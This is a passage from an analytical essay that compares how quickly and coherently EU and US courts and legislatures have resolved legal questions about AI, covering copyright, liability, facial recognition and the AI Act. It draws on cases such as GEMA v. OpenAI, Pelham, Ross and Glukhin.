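*GEMA v. OpenAI* would have been a much better case for the CJEU. The Munich court had already established the facts, and the claim rested on ordinary copyright, so the question of whether a model contains copies would not have been hypothetical. Both sides had asked the court to make a reference to the CJEU, but it refused, as a court of first instance is free to do.

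GEMA benefited in the short term from the court's decision not to refer the case to the CJEU. It got a ruling about a year after it sued, and a referral would probably have added another year and a half. But the ruling depends on a reading of EU law that the CJEU has not confirmed, and the same judges have since used that reading against Suno.

The Higher Regional Court in Munich can now refer the question to the EU's Court of Justice while it hears OpenAI's appeal, but does not have to if a further appeal is possible. If the case reaches Germany's Federal Court of Justice, that court must refer the question unless one of the three exceptions applies. The exception for obvious answers would be hard to invoke while an Advocate General calls parts of his own view provisional. Until a court refers the question, companies could face different answers in different member states under the same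 directive.

Because any judge can make a reference, important questions are likely to reach Luxembourg sooner or later. Suppose ten judges in different countries hear similar disputes, and each has a 10% chance of referring the question. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%.

The procedure does not ensure that the question comes from the court with the clearest facts. On generative AI and copyright, the Hungarian court referred a question with hardly any clear facts, while the Munich court had clear facts but did not refer one.

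### Pelham: two references in one lawsuit

A reference can also fail to end a dispute. In 1997 the producer Moses Pelham took about two seconds of a 1977 recording by the German band Kraftwerk and repeated them throughout a rap song. Two members of Kraftwerk sued. The case has been to the CJEU twice and still isn't over.

| Date | Court | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Hamburg Regional Court | The musicians sued |
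| 2008 and 2012 | Federal Court of Justice | Two rulings, the second in Kraftwerk's favor |
| 2016 | Federal Constitutional Court | Overturned the result because it gave too little weight to artistic freedom |
| June 2017 | Federal Court of Justice | First reference |
| July 2019 | CJEU | Even a very short sample can infringe, unless listeners can't recognize it |
| September 2023 | Federal Court of Justice | Second reference, on the exception for pastiche |
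| April 2026 | CJEU, Grand Chamber | Defined pastiche and sent the case back |

The first reference led to the second. After the CJEU's 2019 ruling, German courts could no longer rely on a broad national exception that had protected artists. In 2021 the German legislature replaced it with an exception for pastiche, a term that EU law used but did not define, so the Federal Court of Justice had to ask the CJEU what it meant. According to the IP Helpdesk's summary, the CJEU answered that a pastiche must be recognizably different from the original and enter into a recognizable creative dialogue with it. The German courts still have to decide whether the rap song meets this test. The definition includes imitations of style, so it may also matter to people who use AI to make pictures or songs in an existing style.

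The two references in Pelham took about 26 and 31 months, or nearly five years in total. That is a long time to interpret a few words, but it is less than a fifth of the time since the musicians sued, and the German courts account for the rest. Pelham is therefore an extreme example of slow litigation and only partly an argument against references.

The case also shows why an Advocate General's opinion shouldn't be treated as a forecast. Szpunar was the Advocate General in the first Pelham reference too, and he advised that any unauthorized sample infringes. The judges instead added the exception for samples that listeners can't recognize. Recognizability is now central to Szpunar's own test for chatbots. In the second reference, the judges stayed closer to the opinion of Nicholas Emiliou, who had required a recognizable artistic engagement with the original, according to MLex's *Pastiche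 copyright exception requires clear artistic link, EU court opinion says* (2025). Their judgment came ten months after his opinion. The same interval would put the *Like Company* judgment in September 2027, though the CJEU often takes less time.

### How the US Supreme Court gets its cases

The US Supreme Court chooses its cases. The losing party in an appeals court can ask it to hear the dispute, and it agrees only if at least four of the nine justices vote in favor. It receives thousands of petitions a year and accepts roughly sixty. Under its rules, disagreement between appeals courts is one of the main reasons to accept a case. When it refuses, it usually gives no explanation and sets no precedent. In March 2026, for example, it refused to hear a case brought by the computer scientist Stephen Thaler, who wanted copyright for a picture his AI system had made without human help.

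*Ross* is the only AI training case that an appeals court has decided, so the appeals courts have had no chance to disagree. The Supreme Court may well wait until the Ninth Circuit in California or the Second Circuit in New York has ruled on chatbots. It could then compare several detailed opinions and use evidence tested at trial. The CJEU, by contrast, must answer every admissible question, and it received the one in *Like Company* before any Hungarian court had decided the case.

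The American approach should lead to better-informed rulings, but in the meantime the law can differ between Philadelphia and San Francisco. The Supreme Court can also take a case without answering the question it raises. In 2022 it agreed to decide whether Section 230 protects the recommendations that YouTube's algorithms make, but in 2023, in *Gonzalez v. Google*, it declined to answer because the claim would have failed anyway. Szpunar wants the CJEU to leave the training questions open for a similar reason.

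The closest American equivalent to a preliminary reference is a question sent from a federal court to a state court. A federal appeals court that is unsure about Florida law can ask the Florida Supreme Court and wait for the answer. In the Tesla appeal, the Eleventh Circuit could do this if the outcome depends on an unsettled point of Florida tort law, but it is not required to.

### Facial recognition before the Strasbourg court

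The European Court of Human Rights takes complaints directly from people who say a state has violated their rights. They must first try the remedies available in their own country, and then have four months to apply. Its leading ruling on AI is *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023).

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin traveled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a protester who was facing prison. The police found pictures of the journey on social media. A week later they arrested him in the metro, and a court fined him 20,000 roubles for holding a demonstration without giving notice. Glukhin believed that the police had used facial recognition twice, first to identify him in the pictures and then to find him through the metro's cameras.

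He could not prove that the police had used the technology, because Russian law did not require them to record its use or tell the people affected. The judges accepted his account anyway, because the police had identified him very quickly, nothing else explained how, and the government did not deny using the technology. He faced a problem similar to that of the job applicant who can't see how software ranked her, but here the judges treated the secrecy as a reason to believe him.

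The judges held unanimously that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and freedom of expression. Under the ruling, a country that uses facial recognition needs detailed rules and strong safeguards, and an especially good justification for using it live. Using it against a peaceful protester who endangered nobody did not meet that standard. The court awarded him 9,800 euros in damages, almost four years after his arrest. He is unlikely to have received the money. Russia had by then left the Council of Europe, the organization behind the Convention, and had passed a law against carrying out the court's new judgments.

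*Glukhin* formally binds only Russia, but it matters more in other countries, where judges know that ignoring it risks a similar ruling against their own country. English courts must take Strasbourg rulings into account under the Human Rights Act 1998, and Brexit did not change this. In 2020, before *Glukhin*, the Court of Appeal held that the police in South Wales had used live facial recognition unlawfully, because their rules left officers too much choice about whom to look for and where. It relied on the same article of the Convention as the privacy part of *Glukhin*, and the common law court and the supranational court reached compatible answers.

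### First questions about the AI Act

The CJEU has said little about the AI Act so far because most of the Act's provisions are new. In November 2024 a district court in Sofia asked it about the Act's right to an explanation, in a dispute between the phone company Yettel and a customer over automated billing. People can use this right when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them. The case is a poor test of the Act because the right did not yet apply when the court asked, and a billing program is unlikely to count as high-risk.

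Better cases will take years to arrive. The duties for hiring tools and credit scoring start to apply in December 2027. If a dispute about them reached a court in early 2028 and the judge referred a question to the CJEU within six months, the CJEU would probably answer around the beginning of 2030, almost nine years after the Commission proposed the Act. The bans already apply and could produce an earlier case. Until the CJEU rules, companies have to rely on the Commission's guidelines, which do not bind the court.

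## Speed and coherence compared across the three fields

Courts and legislatures have taken from seven months to eight years to answer the main legal questions about AI, depending largely on which stage is treated as the end point. The table gives the date of each stage, with the months since the start in parentheses. For disputes, the third column gives the first ruling that answered the main question, so it omits the 2023 ruling in *Ross* that left fair use to a jury. Cells are empty where nothing had happened by 5 December 2026.

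| Case or law | Start | First ruling or adopted text | First binding rule | Rule for the whole market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ross* | May 2020 | February 2025 (57) | September 2026 (76), one federal circuit | |
| *Bartz* | August 2024 | June 2025 (10) | | |
| *Getty* | January 2023 | November 2025 (34) | November 2025 (34), county courts only | |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI* | November 2024 | November 2025 (12) | | |
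| *GEMA v. Suno* | January 2025 | July 2026 (18) | | |
| *Like Company* | April 2025 | | | |
| SCHUFA | October 2018 | December 2023 (62) | December 2023 (62) | December 2023 (62) |
| *Garcia* | October 2024 | May 2025 (7) | | |
| 2019 copyright directive, data mining | September 2016 | April 2019 (31) | June 2021 (57) | September 2024 (96) |
| AI Act | April 2021 | June 2024 (38) | February 2025 (46), bans only | February 2025 (46), bans only |
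| Product Liability Directive | September 2022 | October 2024 (25) | | |

*Ross* ran from May 2020 to September 2026, so its first binding rule took

6 × 12 + 4 = 76 months.

*GEMA v. OpenAI* ran from November 2024 to November 2025, so its first ruling took

1 × 12 + 0 = 12 months,

but that ruling binds no other court.

Two rows have unusual starting points. The SCHUFA row starts with OQ's complaint to a regulator, before she sued. The *Like Company* row starts when the CJEU received the Hungarian court's questions, so it omits the earlier part of the lawsuit.

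Courts usually gave a first answer sooner than legislatures. The seven disputes with a ruling took a median of 18 months to get one, while the three laws took 25, 31 and 38 months to pass. However, five of the eight disputes have not produced a binding rule, and *Bartz* and *Garcia* never will, because they settled. The AI Act's bans applied throughout the EU after 46 months, sooner than the rules from SCHUFA or *Ross*. The rule from *Getty* came sooner still, but it binds only the county courts, which rarely hear such disputes.

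The AI Act's row would show a much longer time if it tracked the duties for hiring tools, which are due in December 2027, 80 months after the proposal. The copyright directive took longest to cover its whole market because Poland, the last member state to adopt the data mining exception, did so more than three years late.

These rows are a poor sample of AI disputes because they cover only cases that became well known, usually after a ruling or a large settlement. They omit, for example, the dozens of American copyright lawsuits still without a ruling on fair use. There are also so few rows that one case can shift the median by months. If the CJEU decides *Like Company* in September 2027, 29 months after it received the questions, the median time to a first ruling will rise from 18 months to 23.5.

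Six of the eight disputes concern American companies, which do much of their training in the United States. American courts can therefore rule first on many questions about training, whatever their method of making law. All three laws in the table come from the EU, so the table can't separate the effect of legislating from the effect of legislating for 27 countries. California's statute on the largest AI models took effect just under a year after legislators introduced it, or just under two years after they introduced the earlier bill that the governor vetoed. The AI Act's first bans took effect 46 months after the European Commission proposed the Act.

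### How long these procedures normally take

Official statistics give a much larger sample, though they cover all subjects. The American figures in the next table are medians from U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile* and *Table B-4A*. The European figures are averages, which a few very slow cases can raise. They come from the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judicial statistics 2025* (2026), the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) and the European Commission.

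| Procedure | Official figure, in months | Example |
|---|---|---|
| US civil lawsuit, filing to end | 6.9 | *Garcia*: 15, to a settlement |
| US civil lawsuit, filing to trial | 33.7 | *Benavides*: about four years |
| US civil lawsuit, filing to appeals ruling | 30.4 | *Ross*: 76 |
| Reference to the CJEU | 16.9 | SCHUFA: 26 |
| EU law agreed at first reading | 17 | AI Act: 38 |
| EU law agreed at second reading | 39 | GDPR: 51 |
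| Delay of overdue national laws under EU directives | 9.7 | Copyright directive in Poland: 39 |

Every example on both sides of the Atlantic took longer than the official figure for its procedure. AI may make cases and laws slower, but the delays may also arise because prominent cases and laws are more contested than average. These figures can't separate the two explanations.

The 6.9-month median is the least useful figure, because most lawsuits end in a settlement or an early dismissal without adding to the law. It is also unstable. It was 22.5 months a year earlier, apparently because courts had closed an unusually large number of old cases. The median for appeals of all kinds is steadier, at between 9.7 and 9.9 months in every year since 2021, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. Court of Appeals*.

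Most of the delay in *Ross* came before the appeal, since Bibas took 57 of the 76 months to reach his second ruling. The Third Circuit heard the appeal on 11 June 2026 and ruled less than four months later, which is normal for that court. Montgomery-Reeves describes the case as an interlocutory appeal, meaning one that a court hears before the lawsuit below has ended. Without that early appeal, the first binding American rule on AI training would have come only after the rest of the lawsuit.

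The newer American cases have not necessarily been slow. In the Ninth Circuit, the median civil case takes 32.3 months from the original filing to the appeals ruling. If the plaintiffs in *Bartz* had continued the case at that pace, they would have received a binding ruling in about April 2027.

Most EU laws pass at first reading, which means that Parliament and the governments agree in a single round. In *Adoption of OLP acts* (2025), the European Parliamentary Research Service puts the share at 86% for the 2019–2024 term, with the other 14% passing at second reading. The average law therefore took about

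0.86 × 17 + 0.14 × 39 = 20 months.

After a directive is adopted, member states must pass national laws to implement it. The copyright and product liability directives each gave them 26 months to do so. A typical directive with that deadline would take 46 months in total to apply, even if every country were on time.

Many EU countries are late in putting directives into national law. The European Commission looked at the seven single-market directives whose deadlines fell in the three months before December 2025 and found that 61.9% of the required national notifications were incomplete. If the Product Liability Directive follows that pattern, about 17 of the 27 countries will miss its deadline of 9 December 2026. Most countries catch up eventually, and across all 1,022 directives only 1.1% of notifications are incomplete.

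On the official figures, an American lawsuit that goes to appeal should produce a binding rule after about 30 months, compared with about 46 months for a directive to apply. But that rule covers only one circuit, and the median behind the 30-month figure includes many routine appeals that add nothing to the law.

### Where the answers still conflict

The next table lists the main remaining conflicts. It leaves out questions on which only one court has ruled. It also leaves out the disagreement between the two Hamburg courts about opt-outs, which the higher court resolved for that case.

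| Question | Conflicting answers | Who could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| **Within the United States** | | |
| Do lost license fees for training count as market harm? | Bibas: yes. Alsup and Chhabria: no | Supreme Court or Congress |
| Does a flood of competing works count? | Alsup: no. Chhabria: yes | Ninth Circuit, for California |
| Does downloading pirated books infringe by itself? | Alsup: yes. Chhabria: considered it together with training | Ninth Circuit, for California |
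| Can job applicants bring disparate impact claims over age? | Lin: yes. Two appeals courts: no | Supreme Court or Congress |
| **Within the EU** | | |
| Which standard governs a chatbot's false statement in Germany? | Munich: liability as a disturber. Hamm: not in unfair competition law | Federal Court of Justice |
| When is a company at fault for harm caused by its AI? | 27 national laws | A new EU law |
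| **Between systems** | | |
| Does an owner's opt-out restrict training? | EU: yes, if the data mining exception covers it. US: no such rule | A treaty |
| Was Suno's copying in America lawful? | Munich: no. American judges: two accepted training on books, but none has ruled on Suno | Nobody for both countries |
| Is software a product? | EU: yes, under the new directive. Florida: one judge, for an app's design only | State courts or legislatures, for the US |
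| Can rejected job applicants demand an explanation of an automated decision? | EU: generally yes. US: generally no | Congress, for the US |

The list has four conflicts within the United States and two within the EU, but this is weak evidence that EU law is more coherent. American judges have ruled on more of these questions, and each additional ruling can contradict any earlier one. Going from three rulings to ten raises the number of pairs that could conflict from three to 45.

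The conflicts also differ in seriousness. Three of the American ones are between trial judges, whose rulings do not bind other judges. For a developer, the answer could still depend on which judge got the case, because Alsup and Chhabria sat in the same court. The dispute over age claims is harder to resolve because it involves two appeals courts, whose rulings bind the trial courts below them.

Such splits are common in American law. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026) lists 97 decisions from 2025 in which an appeals court acknowledged a split that still existed in July 2026. Seven of the decisions concern labor and employment and two concern privacy, but none of the list's 24 subject headings is copyright. The Supreme Court decided 68 argued cases in each of its 2023 and 2024 terms, and often about 70% of its cases involve apparent conflicts. At that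 rate, it hears roughly 48 such cases a year, about half the number on the 2025 list, which covers only subjects of interest to Congress.

In the EU, one judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union can end a conflict, but only if a national judge refers the question to it. The court received 61 references from German courts in 2025, 17 from French courts and 9 from Irish courts. Germany and France are both civil law countries, and their populations differ far less than their numbers of references, so the gap probably has more to do with the habits of their courts than with civil law.

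The table omits the best-known conflict between the systems because that conflict is mostly only apparent. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), an article in a British journalists' union newsletter, concludes that the Suno ruling directly contradicted *Getty* on whether a model copies its training material. It reports that the Munich judges compared the model to a JPEG picture or an MP3 recording, which discards some detail but still stores the work. That comparison is a good answer to the claim that weights can never contain a copy, but Smith did not have to consider it because Getty never alleged that the model stored its works.

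### How each system corrects a mistake

In every federal appeals court, the first published decision on a question binds that court's later three-judge panels. If Authors Alliance is right that the Third Circuit misapplied the merger doctrine in *Ross*, the mistake would last until a larger panel of the Third Circuit, the Supreme Court or Congress corrected it, according to the Congressional Research Service. Judges in California could meanwhile ignore the ruling, so the mistake would affect fewer people but the law would be less uniform.

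Congress rarely corrects appeals courts. One study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that Congress passed laws to overrule or confirm appeals court decisions 65 times between 1990 and 1998, or about seven times a year. Another found 104 laws overriding Supreme Court decisions over roughly the same period. Members of Congress have difficulty following thousands of appeals rulings, which still seems a plausible explanation even though the figures are old.

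An appeal usually corrects a recent mistake more quickly, if one of the parties wants to continue the case. The settlement in *Bartz* ruled that out. Both Munich rulings were still open to correction in the summer of 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), an article on the music website laut.de. Other German courts can disagree in the meantime, so a mistaken German ruling does less damage than a mistaken binding precedent, but a correct one also gives companies less certainty.

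The CJEU's mistakes are harder to correct, since nobody can appeal its judgments. A national court can ask the same question again, but the CJEU took 16 years to abandon its ruling on the HAG coffee trade mark. The EU legislature can also amend the provision the CJEU interpreted, unless the ruling rests on the treaties, which only the member states can change.

Legislatures can correct their own rules faster when they agree on what to change. The EU amended the AI Act in just over eight months, about half the average for a law agreed at first reading. But much of that amendment postponed duties, which is easier than replacing a rule that turned out to be wrong. Amending a directive takes longer because each country then has to change its own statute.

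If a country writes a directive into its law incorrectly, the Commission can take it to the CJEU. The European Commission's *Enforcement tools* puts the average length of a single-market infringement case at 44.5 months, and countries that lose in court take another 64 months on average to comply. The two averages may cover different cases, but together they suggest that a government that fights the case and loses can keep a faulty rule for about nine years.

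Repeal is the most complete correction, but it can take decades. The EU adopted the old Product Liability Directive in 1985. The new one repeals it 41 years later, and only for products sold from then on. Legislators can also drop a rule before it takes effect, as the Commission did when it announced the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive 29 months after proposing it. The withdrawal avoided any mistakes in the proposal but left the 27 national laws on fault as they were.

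Courts and legislatures also treat past conduct differently. When a court overrules a precedent, it normally applies the new rule to the dispute before it, and often to other past events. If a developer trained a model in 2024 in reliance on a favorable ruling, and a higher court rejected that ruling in 2028, the developer could owe damages for the training. An amended statute usually applies only to later conduct, which protects developers that followed the old rule but leaves people harmed under that rule without a remedy.
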